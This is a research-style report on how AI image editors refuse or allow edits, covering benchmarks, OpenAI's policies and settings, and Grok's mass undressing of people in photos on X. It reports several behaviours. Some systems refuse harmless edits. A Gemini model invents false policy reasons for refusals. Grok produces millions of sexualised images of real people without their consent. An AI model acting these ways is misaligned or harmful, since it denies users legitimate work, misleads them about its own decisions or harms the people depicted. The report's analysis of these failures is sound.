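EditSafetyBench's neutral instructions also leave out the edits that people most often want, which are changes to the surroundings and to people. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of how people edit photos of their own memories, 62 of the participants' 133 edit requests concerned the surroundings and 54 concerned people. Replacing a background or removing a person gives the checks more to flag than changing the brightness does, so such edits may be refused more often. A new test with the same photos and more realistic instructions could check this inference.

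### Why wording outweighed the picture

In EditSafetyBench, the instruction affected refusals much more than the image did. When the image was safe, replacing a neutral instruction with a harmful one raised Gemini's refusal rate from 10.6 to 86.9 percent. Replacing the safe image with an unsafe one while keeping the neutral instruction raised it only to 24.2 percent. GPT's results were similar. When the instruction was harmful, whether the image was safe or unsafe changed the refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT.

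OpenAI's moderation tool ranked the same combinations in the opposite order, giving unsafe images with neutral instructions an average score of 0.195 and safe images with harmful instructions 0.113. Yang and colleagues describe the editing systems as "text-aware, vision-blind".

"Blind" is too strong, because an unsafe image more than doubled Gemini's refusals of neutral edits and more than tripled GPT's. The harmful instructions were openly harmful, so a good system should refuse them whatever the photo shows, and the tiny gap in refusals between safe and unsafe images is expected. Whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photo is debatable, as the researchers acknowledge.

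The protective edits are better evidence that the systems' refusals depended too little on how text and image fit together. Both systems refused protective edits of unsafe images, such as hiding an injury before sharing a photo, only slightly less often than neutral edits, such as sharpening the same photo. Gemini refused 20.2 percent of the protective edits and 24.2 percent of the neutral ones, while GPT refused 20.5 and 22.4 percent.

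GPT also seemed to react to particular words. It refused every request that used one of the harmful instructions but allowed 33 percent of those that used another, although the moderation tool had scored both instructions the same. Yang and colleagues suspect that a keyword triggered the refusals, but they can't inspect the system to confirm this.

Wording probably matters less in ordinary use than in this test. A third of the benchmark's instructions were deliberately harmful, whereas people editing holiday photos rarely ask for anything that sounds dangerous. If all the instructions are as mild as "brighten this", differences between the photos will account for more of the refusals.

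### The same model with and without a service around it

Qwen Local completed all 5,940 requests, including every harmful one. The Qwen API uses the same underlying model, according to the paper, but it blocked 1.7 percent of requests with safe images and 11.8 percent of those with unsafe images. These blocks must therefore have come from the service Alibaba built around the model.

The service returned a 404 error instead of a refusal message, and the researchers recorded it as a technical failure because they couldn't see the cause. The pattern suggests a safety filter, because a broken connection would not fail seven times as often for unsafe images as for harmless ones. The service also blocked 61.9 percent of requests with unsafe sexual images. Users who received the error could easily have mistaken a refusal for a technical fault.

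The Qwen API appears to filter mainly by image, although Yang and colleagues suggest that it uses a basic text filter. In their tests, 1.5 percent of requests with a safe image and neutral instructions were blocked. An unsafe image raised that share to 12.0 percent, while harmful wording with a safe image raised it only to 2.1 percent. Qwen was far more lenient than Gemini and GPT, and it reacted to a different part of the request than they did.

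Outsiders can't separate the model's own refusals from the service's in the same way for Gemini or GPT, because neither model is openly available. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the model itself may refuse to generate an image, or the service may block the prompt or the response. Gemini's refusals are therefore probably a mixture of both.

### Tests of newer models

EditSafetyBench tested models from Google and OpenAI, but not their newest ones, and it did not test Grok. Several 2026 studies cover newer models, but none repeats the same measurement.

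In the closest study, *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Grok Imagine, GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in June. They wanted to protect photos from unwanted edits by making safety checks reject them. They used 100 images with varied edit requests and 48 photos of people, each with an instruction to put the person in an office. For comparison, they also tried older forms of protection, most of which don't target the safety checks. These older protections rarely stopped any of the three services from making the edit.

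All three services, including Grok, probably refuse few ordinary edits of this kind. The evidence is indirect, because the photos contained slight alterations and the study was not designed to measure over-refusal. The evidence also suggests that OpenAI's public moderation tool does not reliably predict what its image editor will refuse. Nasery and colleagues warn that an image can get a high score from the tool and still pass the editor's own check.

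A September study suggests a much higher refusal rate for the same Google model, though it tested text prompts rather than edits. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used lists of social stereotypes to write 1,831 scene descriptions that left the stereotype out, then requested three pictures of each. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 18 of the 5,493 requests (0.3 percent). Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana 2, returned none for 21.2 percent overall and 44.0 percent of the prompts about race.

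The prompt "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order" failed all three times, and Dai and colleagues count such cases as refusals. Some may not have been safety decisions, because "being described" could be read as a request for words, and the model sometimes answered with text in the chat interface. The prompts also came from lists of stereotypes, so the 21.2 percent figure is a poor guide to how often the model refuses to draw a birthday cake, and a worse guide to how often it refuses to edit an uploaded photo.

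Which provider looks stricter can depend on the requests tested. Gemini was stricter than GPT on EditSafetyBench's harmless edits, but *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), by Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, found the reverse with the same two models. When asked to make AI-generated faces look as if they belonged to a particular race and sexual orientation, GPT refused about 24 percent of the 8,016 requests and Gemini refused five.

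These requests were not harmless, since the resulting pictures often reflected stereotypes. But they show that a provider can be lenient about one subject and strict about another. GPT's refusal rate also varied with the photos. Given identical instructions, it refused 16.6 percent of the requests for faces from one dataset and 29.9 percent for faces from another.

### OVERT and the older text-only systems

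The first large test of over-refusal in image generators was *OVERT*, published in May 2025, when most people still made AI images from text alone. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, including privacy, copyright, violence and self-harm. One is a request for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

The researchers designed the prompts to cause refusals. They used a language model to turn risky-sounding questions into image requests, write further prompts, and remove any that seemed harmful. They then asked Chameleon-7B, an open model, eight times whether it would draw each remaining prompt, and kept those it refused often enough. The results therefore describe unusually difficult requests rather than everyday ones.

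The researchers tested the systems on a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts and on 1,785 harmful ones. They tested the web version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 by hand, on 100 prompts per category. A "safe response" to a harmful prompt is a refusal or a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
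| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The way people access an image generator can greatly affect how often it refuses harmless prompts. The API version of DALL-E 3 refused 18.5 percent of them, and the web version refused 51.7 percent. For prompts about private individuals, the API refused 7.5 percent and the web version refused 88.0 percent. The researchers guess that OpenAI applied stricter policies on the web because it served a broader public. Another possible cause is the web version's chat model, which could refuse a prompt before the image generator received it.

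The web version refused 33 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the API did, but only 19 points more of the harmful ones. In the illegal activities category, it refused harmless prompts more often (74.0 percent) than their harmful counterparts (67.0 percent). FLUX1.1 Pro did the same, but the researchers had set its filter to the strictest level, so its results may not reflect what most users experienced.

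*OVERT* reports a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 would mean the two always rise together. It seems to count each system's results in different categories as separate points. Ranking the five systems by their averages in the table instead gives a correlation of 0.7.

A system that refuses more prompts overall will tend to refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless ones, so some correlation between the two rates is almost inevitable. But some systems handle the trade-off better than others. The DALL-E 3 API responded safely to more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, and refused fewer harmless ones. *OVERT* attributes this to the API's use of a language model to judge prompts.

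Companies have since replaced most of these systems, so the percentages are out of date, but the prompts are still useful as a difficult test. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) used them to evaluate a filter that can stop an image during generation, and found that harmless prompts resembling unsafe ones still caused false positives.

*OVERT* contains no uploaded photos, and uploading even a blank image can change whether a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by attaching a plain white image to text requests that sound risky but are harmless. The models it tested answer in text and don't edit pictures, so the result is only a reason to be cautious about applying refusal rates from text-only requests to photo editing.

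### What user complaints can show

User complaints often describe the kinds of edits that the benchmarks leave out. *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 2.5 blocked colour correction and a background change on a personal photo with a partly hidden face, and gave no reason. *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT's image-generation tools almost useless*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that ChatGPT can refuse an ordinary edit moments after accepting a very similar one.

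Such posts are good evidence that people experience these failures, and they suggest edits for researchers to test. They are weaker evidence of the cause. The Gemini user blamed an overly strict policy on changing people's identity, but without an error message, readers can't rule out a nudity check, a mistake about the person's age or a technical fault.

Complaints about refusals can be misleading. In a thread called *OpenAI's Image Generation Is Becoming Useless*, a user wrote that ChatGPT always refused a harmless request for a wooden ship at night, and suspected that its filters treated ships and night scenes as dangerous. Another user replied that the prompt was not blocked. The original poster then shared a longer exchange in which the refused prompt also asked for the style of Frank Miller, a living comics artist. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it would refuse requests for living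 artists' styles, so this broad rule probably caused the refusal.

Nobody can calculate a refusal rate from complaints, because nobody knows how many edits succeeded. People who get the picture they wanted rarely post about it, and many who are refused don't post either. The number of posts also depends on how many people use a product and how annoyed they are. At billions of images a week, even very rare mistakes can produce enough true complaints to fill a forum. The same limits apply to the many complaints about Grok.

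A complaint would be more useful if it included the original photo, the full instruction, the app or API used, the date and the exact error. Other people could then repeat the request and count the refusals. But many users have good reason not to publish the photo, especially if it shows their children.

### Why an edit can fail once and pass later

Repeating a request doesn't always produce the same decision. Datta and colleagues sent each image and instruction five times under identical conditions. Gemini's decisions were consistent, but GPT sometimes refused a request on one attempt and carried it out on another. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, also found that repeating a refused request sometimes worked. The harmless prompts refused in that test included a request to GPT Image 2 for a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

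One likely reason the same request can be refused on one attempt and accepted on another is that the generator draws a new picture each time, so the final check judges a different picture. If the check would block one in ten of the possible pictures, a user who tried five times would have a 41 percent chance of seeing both successes and refusals. A language model that judges requests can also reach different decisions on the same request. Requests close to a threshold are the most likely to be affected, because a small change in the score can reverse the decision.

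Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether a request is refused. DeVilling (2026) tested this in *The Violation State*, using ChatGPT's web version in November 2025. In each of 30 conversations, he uploaded a watermarked property photo and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text, which it refused to do. He then asked it to recreate the room, which it also refused, and to make four unrelated pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup.

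ChatGPT refused 116 of those 120 harmless requests. In ten new conversations without the watermarked photo, it carried out all 40 requests. It also wrote a short program whenever DeVilling asked for one, so only image generation was affected. The effect did not noticeably fade during the conversations, which lasted up to about nine minutes.

DeVilling suggests two explanations. ChatGPT might flag the whole conversation after a violation, or its image filter might read the earlier messages and connect them with the new request. The experiment doesn't show which is right. It also can't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of uploading a photo, because the ten comparison conversations contained no photo. A better comparison would have begun with a harmless edit of the same picture. One person ran the study in one day, and OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's behaviour since.

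A request can also succeed later because the provider has changed something. Nasery and colleagues note that companies can adjust their moderation without announcing it, so they repeated all their experiments on a single day. In the Google forum thread *Image generation limitations, 2.0 Flash Image Gen*, Andy_Sneddon complained that he could not generate anything. When someone later asked whether the problem continued, he replied that it now worked. Neither explained what had changed, so the cause could have been a filter or an ordinary fault.

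Refusals can also differ between a company's web version and its API, so two people can accurately report opposite results from the same company's image tools. In March 2026, Datta and colleagues found that the web version of GPT refused identity edits that its API had often carried out, while the web version of Gemini still made them.

### Why the stated reason may be invented

In March 2025, a developer asked an experimental Gemini model for a picture of a dog. The model refused, citing a policy on health and medical content, on the grounds that the picture might promote veterinary advice. The developer's post, *Every image generation prompt to 2.0-flash-exp-image-generation*, lists other refusals, including a kettle because someone could use it as a weapon and a pillow because it might endanger children. When the developer asked for a generic, unidentifiable dog, the model refused on the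 grounds that the picture might reveal personal information.

Someone replied that the developer seemed to be using a chat function rather than an image-generation function. If so, the model probably couldn't produce a picture through that connection and generated a false policy explanation instead. Another developer reported similar refusals with different functions, so the technical cause remains uncertain. Still, a single fault affecting every image request is much more likely than Google having separate rules against dogs, kettles and pillows.

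A language model can give such reasons even without a record of what blocked the picture, because it writes a plausible continuation of the conversation. Safety policies are a common explanation for refusals, so a model can easily cite one after a technical failure. The explanation may sound specific because the model fits it to the words in the request, as it did with the kettle.

ChatGPT sometimes explained its refusals correctly. In 13 of DeVilling's 30 conversations, it suggested that the earlier requests were causing it to block harmless ones, which matched the results of the experiment. But it also sometimes advised trying a different prompt, which almost never helped within the same conversation. A user who saw only one of these replies could not have known whether to believe it.

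Developers can be misled too. In a forum post called *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, a developer described receiving only the code "IMAGE_OTHER" from Gemini. An "Analyze errors" button in the developer's own app then displayed an explanation that the model had made a picture and an internal safety filter had blocked it. That explanation came from the app, not Google, and may have been a language model's guess. An error code from the provider is better evidence than a chatbot's explanation, but this code is too vague to identify the rule or check that stopped the picture.

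## OpenAI's rules and settings

An image editor's strictness depends on the provider's written rules, the thresholds of its checks, and the app or interface people use. All three vary at OpenAI. The company has changed its rules about public figures, it lets developers choose looser filtering for their own apps, and some developers report that ChatGPT generates images that the API blocks.

### From a ban on public figures to an opt-out

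OpenAI tried to stop its DALL-E models, which preceded 4o image generation, from making any picture of a public figure. The rule applied both to a teacher who wanted a cartoon of the president signing a treaty and to someone who wanted to fake a scandal.

OpenAI dropped its ban on pictures of adult public figures when it launched 4o image generation in March 2025. The programmer Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, highlighted this change as much more permissive. ChatGPT could now often draw a public figure from a text prompt, under the same safeguards as edits of uploaded photos of people. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and any picture that broke its rules on subjects such as violence, hate or erotic content. Adults could opt out of being drawn. OpenAI expected the change to help with educational, historical, satirical and political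 pictures.

An opt-out list is easier to apply to text than to photos. If a prompt names a senator, the system can check the list for the name, but with an uploaded selfie it would have to recognise the senator's face. The list also does little for private people, because a model that has never learned what someone's neighbour looks like can't draw him from his name but can redraw him from a photo.

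For a while, both the old and new rules applied because OpenAI released the new generator gradually. Willison noted that some ChatGPT users still got DALL-E without any sign of which model they were using. Two people could therefore ask for the same picture of a politician on the same day and get opposite answers. OpenAI later added a note to images made with DALL-E.

### Jang's case against "blanket refusals"

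In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang described the launch as a move from "blanket refusals" in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She called for humility, arguing that people at AI companies can't foresee most of the uses others will find for a new tool and shouldn't decide what everyone else may create. She also argued that companies overlook the downside of inaction, because nobody sees the good ideas and pictures that a refusal prevents.

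The opt-out list follows from the first argument. If OpenAI had protected only famous people, it would have had to decide who was important enough. It preferred to let anyone its models could depict choose whether to opt out.

Jang's examples include two photo edits that the model used to refuse, "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". She blamed a lack of clear guidelines, so the cause was neither a broad rule nor a badly set threshold. The model seems to have treated the subject itself as offensive, which Jang said implied that something was wrong with being heavy or looking Asian. The team responded by asking whether a picture could do real harm or merely made OpenAI's staff uncomfortable.

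That question is useful for people writing a policy, but a safety system often can't answer it. The instruction "Make this person heavier" doesn't show whether it came from a costume designer working with an actor or a bully targeting a classmate. The system can act when the instruction reveals the purpose. OpenAI's guide for developers gives the example of a blocked request for a poster "humiliating my coworker with insulting captions."

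Hate symbols pose the same problem. Jang rejected a complete ban on swastikas because they also appear in educational and cultural settings, and wrote that OpenAI was working on better ways to detect harmful uses. A complete ban would prevent a museum from sharpening a 1938 photo of a town square with swastikas in it, but allowing some uses means the system has to distinguish the museum's edit from propaganda, which may use the same photo.

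Jang gave no figures, so her essay is evidence only of what OpenAI intended, and later tests show mixed results. When Datta and colleagues asked for edits that changed a face's apparent race and sexual orientation, OpenAI's model refused about 24 percent of them. Those requests went further than Jang's example about eyes, but the refusals suggest that some of the old reluctance remained. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT also sometimes refused to imitate the Studio Ghibli style, citing copyright, although OpenAI allowed it. If copyright was the real reason, those were over-refusals.

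The Decoder also doubted that Jang had given all of OpenAI's reasons. It pointed to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 had very few limits on images, and to political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". Both motives are plausible, but the article gives no direct evidence that either influenced the decision. If they did, Jang's arguments could still be right, but OpenAI could more easily tighten its rules again if the pressure reversed.

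### The rules in force in late 2026

Several sets of rules now apply to an edit at once. OpenAI's general usage policies cover all its products, and it still requires explicit consent for edits of real people, though it doesn't seem to enforce that rule literally. As written, the rule requires a user to get his senator's consent before brightening a selfie of the two of them, even though the opt-out policy lets him generate a new picture of the senator without asking.

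OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, reorganises this document around five values, including harm minimisation, honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. These values apply to everything a model does, not specifically to images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. OpenAI sets those boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

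The part most relevant to photo edits is a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what someone wants. If a woman explains that she needs a clearer photo of a mole on her chest for her doctor, a model that follows this guidance should give weight to her explanation. Even if the chat model accepts it, the later checks on the photo and the finished picture can block the edit.

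The update alone probably did not change many decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases. Most refused family photos are hard cases because they lie close to a boundary.

The system cards give a few more clues about what OpenAI tries to stop. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI says its smaller test categories cover subjects including religious figures, religious satire and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". It doesn't explain when a picture of a religious figure breaks the rules, so someone who wants to restore a faded family icon can't tell from the card whether the request is acceptable.

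### What the "moderation" setting changes

OpenAI's API has a "moderation" setting that gives developers some control over how strict the filtering is. OpenAI describes the default value, "auto", as standard filtering that "seeks to limit creating certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content", and the other value, "low", as "less restrictive filtering".

OpenAI doesn't list the categories or publish any thresholds, so "low" could work in at least two ways:

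- It could raise the thresholds, so that "auto" would block a borderline beach photo and "low" would let it through.
- It could switch off the checks for some categories, such as gore that OpenAI considers suitable for adults but not for teenagers. A Halloween photo with fake wounds would then pass under "low", but the beach photo would get the same answer as before.

The phrase "certain categories" fits the second possibility slightly better. OpenAI (2025) used the phrase "potentially age-inappropriate content" to describe what it limited for ChatGPT users it believed to be under 18, which suggests that "auto" protects an audience that may include teenagers. Both mechanisms could also operate together.

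OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images under its content policy, whichever value the developer chooses. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are therefore still forbidden under "low". The "low" value is most likely to help people whose pictures the policy allows but the standard filter blocks.

The person editing the photo usually can't change this setting. If the app's developer never changes it, everyone who uses the app gets "auto". Two photo apps built on the same OpenAI model can therefore respond differently to the same request, and their users may not know why.

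OpenAI brought its new image model to the API in April 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. At first, developers could choose "low" moderation for pictures made from text but not for edits of uploaded ones, as nikonaskida complained a month later in *No option to lower moderation for image edit*. The API had blocked a request for a video thumbnail in the style of one image with a face taken from another, although ChatGPT had carried out the same edit.

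There was a reason to be stricter with edits, because people also make deepfakes by swapping faces, but OpenAI has since changed this. *Create image edit*, its current technical reference for edits, lists the setting with the same two values and "auto" as the default. It describes the setting only as a "moderation level".

The same reference allows up to 16 input images in one edit, which gives the filters more chances to flag something by mistake. If a check wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless photos, independently of each other, and one flag were enough to block the edit, a family collage of 16 photos would have about a 15 percent chance of refusal, compared with 1 percent for a single photo.

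OpenAI's older models never had the setting. In a forum complaint, *DALL-E API*, a developer reported that DALL-E 2 and 3 had begun to reject innocent-looking prompts, such as "Angry teddy bears attack!" The developer suspected that OpenAI had applied the newer model's prompt filter to the old models without the option to relax it. OpenAI didn't confirm this in the complaint, but it is possible, because a company can change the checks around a model without changing the model. According to OpenAI's *Create image*, the company retired both models on 12 May 2026, so the question no longer matters in practice for DALL-E users.

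### When ChatGPT accepts what the API blocks

The API can seem stricter than ChatGPT, even with "moderation" set to "low". In *API Issue*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes asking gpt-image-2, the API version of Images 2.0, for a television aerobics show led by two women in goth make-up and black leotards. The prompt specified that the picture should be non-sexual, but the API blocked it as "sexual", at the output stage according to the error message. ChatGPT made the picture when the developer pasted in the same text.

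Another developer in the thread had similar trouble generating images of a woman getting ready for a party and two women whispering secrets. A third, who used only the API, had not run into the problem. All the examples were images generated from text prompts, so they don't show how the API treats uploaded photos.

These reports are also anecdotes, and one attempt in ChatGPT and one through the API prove little. Suppose both refused a borderline request half the time. In a quarter of comparisons, the API would refuse and ChatGPT would accept by chance. Only the people who saw that result would have reason to complain that the API was stricter.

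Asking for several pictures at once could also make a request more likely to fail. The developer had asked the API for six versions of the aerobics show at once and received none. If the output check had a 20 percent chance of flagging each version, and one flag stopped the whole batch, a request for six pictures would fail 74 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single picture. But the developer wrote that other requests sometimes returned only some of the pictures, so one flag doesn't always stop a batch.

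A third possibility is that ChatGPT and the API produced different pictures. In ChatGPT, a chat model can interpret a request before the image tool draws, and the thinking mode of Images 2.0 was better at turning risky requests into acceptable pictures. If ChatGPT drew the women in less revealing leotards, the output check had less to flag. However, the API also blocked at least one of the longer, AI-written prompts the developer tried, which is some evidence against this explanation.

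OpenAI may also know more about a ChatGPT user than about someone using a developer's app. ChatGPT has the user's account and an estimate of their age, while the developer's request identified its user only as "image-editor-user", which could be anybody. OpenAI might filter more strictly when it can't tell whether the person is an adult, or it might simply have chosen a lower threshold for the API. Either would make the API stricter than ChatGPT, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

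However, two older studies, *OVERT* and one by Datta and colleagues, found OpenAI's web version stricter than its API, so neither is always stricter. The API may be stricter about tight clothing, and ChatGPT about changes to someone's identity.

A better test would send the same photo and instruction through ChatGPT and the API many times, one picture at a time. The API also offers "chatgpt-image-latest", which, judging by its name, may be the model ChatGPT uses. If so, testers could include it to find out whether a difference comes from the model or from the checks around it.

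### Did Images 2.5 become less strict?

The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe two changes that might reduce false positives. The combined check of the photo and the instruction appears only in the 2.5 card. OpenAI also changed how it evaluates its safety checks. It used to match pictures to categories, and now uses what it calls "outcome-based evaluation of real harmful-output risk".

OpenAI announced the second change before Images 2.5, in the April 2026 card for Images 2.0. In September, it added that it had studied how harms appear in actual use of its products.

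For example, a category test would count a picture of a school play with a pool of stage blood as violence, but an outcome test, which is based on whether the picture could harm anyone, should count it as safe. The outcome test changes how OpenAI grades its system, but doesn't automatically change what the system blocks. Users benefit only if OpenAI then adjusts the checks, for example by retraining a classifier that the new test shows to be too sensitive.

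The combined check has a similar limitation. If any check can block an edit by itself, an extra check can only add refusals. False positives fall if OpenAI lets the combined check overrule the others, or loosens the others because the combined check catches what they would then miss.

Adding a combined check could raise or lower the share of harmless edits refused, depending on whether OpenAI also loosened its text and image checks. If, hypothetically, those two checks each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless edits, together they refuse about 2 percent, assuming independent errors. A combined check that wrongly flags another 0.5 percent raises the total to about 2.5 percent. If OpenAI then loosened the first two checks so that each wrongly flagged only 0.3 percent, the total would drop to about 1.1 percent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it loosened any checks.

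The results for sexual content, the category closest to photos with bare skin, give no clear sign that it did. OpenAI tested all three models on the same hostile prompts:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

In the last column, Sunburst's rate is a quarter of the older model's, but the difference may be only three pictures. All the percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that the models showed one, two and four violating pictures. The statistical test OpenAI used could not have found a significant difference between one and four, no matter how many prompts both models failed on.

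Sunburst also blocked slightly more sexual prompts than Images 2.0 and produced the same share of safe pictures. Flare blocked fewer, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The clearest change was in the hate category. Sunburst blocked 11.9 percent of those prompts, compared with 16.9 percent for Images 2.0, and the share of violating pictures stayed at 0.36 percent. So the new models may well be less likely to refuse a harmless picture on a hateful-sounding theme, such as the museum's 1938 photo. There is no comparable evidence that they are less likely to refuse a photo of a family in swimwear.

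Neither card includes a test of harmless edits, although OpenAI has had a method for measuring over-refusal since March 2025. Neither card reports separate results for ChatGPT and the API, or for the "auto" and "low" settings, so the cards can't be used to check the developers' complaints.

Testing whether OpenAI's refusal rate has fallen would be fairly cheap. EditSafetyBench found that an older OpenAI model refused 0.7 percent of harmless edits to everyday photos. A tester would need about 6,700 independent requests for each of two models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to half that rate. OpenAI's example output cost for one Images 2.6 picture is about 2.5 cents. At that price, the roughly 13,400 pictures would cost about $330, plus the charge for processing the uploaded photos.

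## Grok's swings between permissive and strict

OpenAI started with strict rules about pictures of people and later relaxed some of them. Elon Musk's company xAI instead launched its image tools with few limits on sexual content, then tightened those limits in January 2026 after people had used its chatbot Grok to digitally undress strangers in photos on a huge scale.

On the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, anyone can mention @Grok in a post, and the chatbot replies publicly in the same thread, with a picture if the user asked for one. Grok also has its own app and website, where conversations are private. xAI's limits on X have often differed from those in the app and on the website.

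### What xAI allowed in 2025

xAI launched Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and videos, in August 2025. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit group, the "spicy" mode introduced that month let users make adult content, including full nudity. A nude picture from Grok was therefore not necessarily a filter failure, because xAI had decided to allow nudity.

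Allowing nudity makes it harder to protect real people. A provider that forbids all nudity can stop many fake nudes with an ordinary nudity classifier. If nudity is allowed, the system also has to determine whether the person in the picture is real, which is much harder.

xAI's acceptable use policy at the time (xAI, 2025) prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualising children and violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity (control over the use of one's likeness). The product did not reliably enforce those rules. Mashable (2025) tested Grok Imagine just after launch and found that it lacked the usual guardrails against deepfakes and sexual content.

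The policy also had no clause on undressing people. A picture of a colleague in a bikini is humiliating if she never agreed to it, but it isn't clearly pornographic. It might violate her privacy or right of publicity, but a safety system would struggle to apply such a general legal rule to one photo and a one-sentence request. OpenAI's ChatGPT applied a clearer rule when Bloomberg tested it in January 2026, replying that it could not change real people's clothing into "sexualised attire".

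xAI had some warning of what was coming. *404 Media* published an article in May 2025 about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind fake intimate images, lists among its sources.

### Millions of images in days

xAI rolled out new image-editing features for Grok in December 2025. A user could now reply to a stranger's photo with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result underneath. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why this made abuse so much easier. Previously, an abuser had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo of the target, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single public post did all of this.

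Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

*Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by The Star, describes one of the people targeted, a 23-year-old student named Maddie who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. Maddie and her friends reported the images to X but received no response.

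Four groups or researchers counted such images in different ways:

- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, collected 20,000 of Grok's images and had a Google vision model describe them. A manual check of 100 images supported the results.
- Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand.
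- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result.
- Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours.

| Count | Period | Sexualised or minimally dressed | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images | Not estimated |
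| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million (women only) | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or 3.0 million | About 11,400 |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | 85% of images | About 6,700 |

The hourly figures in the second and third rows are averages over the whole period. Oh's is the lowest of the three, even though she found the highest share of sexualised images. If her hourly figure and her share describe the same images, Grok posted about 7,900 pictures an hour in total, compared with an average of more than 20,000 in the Times data. She may have seen only part of Grok's output, or measured a quieter day. Her hourly figure is still far above the average of 79 new pictures an hour on the other five leading websites for such images.

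The company Copyleaks counted far fewer such images, about one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator. This doesn't contradict the larger figures, because the count was made at the very start of the surge and covered only the images Copyleaks could see.

The main counts differ mostly because they use different definitions. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. Sampling error explains little of the difference, because CCDH's 65 percent comes from 20,000 randomly chosen images and has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. None of the four figures is a count of abuse. According to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis, CCDH did not establish how many of the pictures lacked consent, and some may have shown people who consented or who don't exist.

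The figure for children is less certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 101 pictures in CCDH's sample probably showed sexualised children, which scales up to an estimate of 23,338. With so few pictures, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 pictures of girls or very young women in minimal clothing among 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate, though in an earlier period and with a different method. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" CSAM images. That overstates what CCDH showed, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and an image that CCDH counts as sexualised may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

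X had evidence about consent that most image editors lack, because it could see whether the person requesting an edit had posted the photo. In Bouchaud's data, about 95 percent of posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. That doesn't prove a lack of consent, since people also post pictures of others and friends make harmless jokes in replies. But X could have treated a request to undress someone in another user's photo as especially suspicious without using facial recognition.

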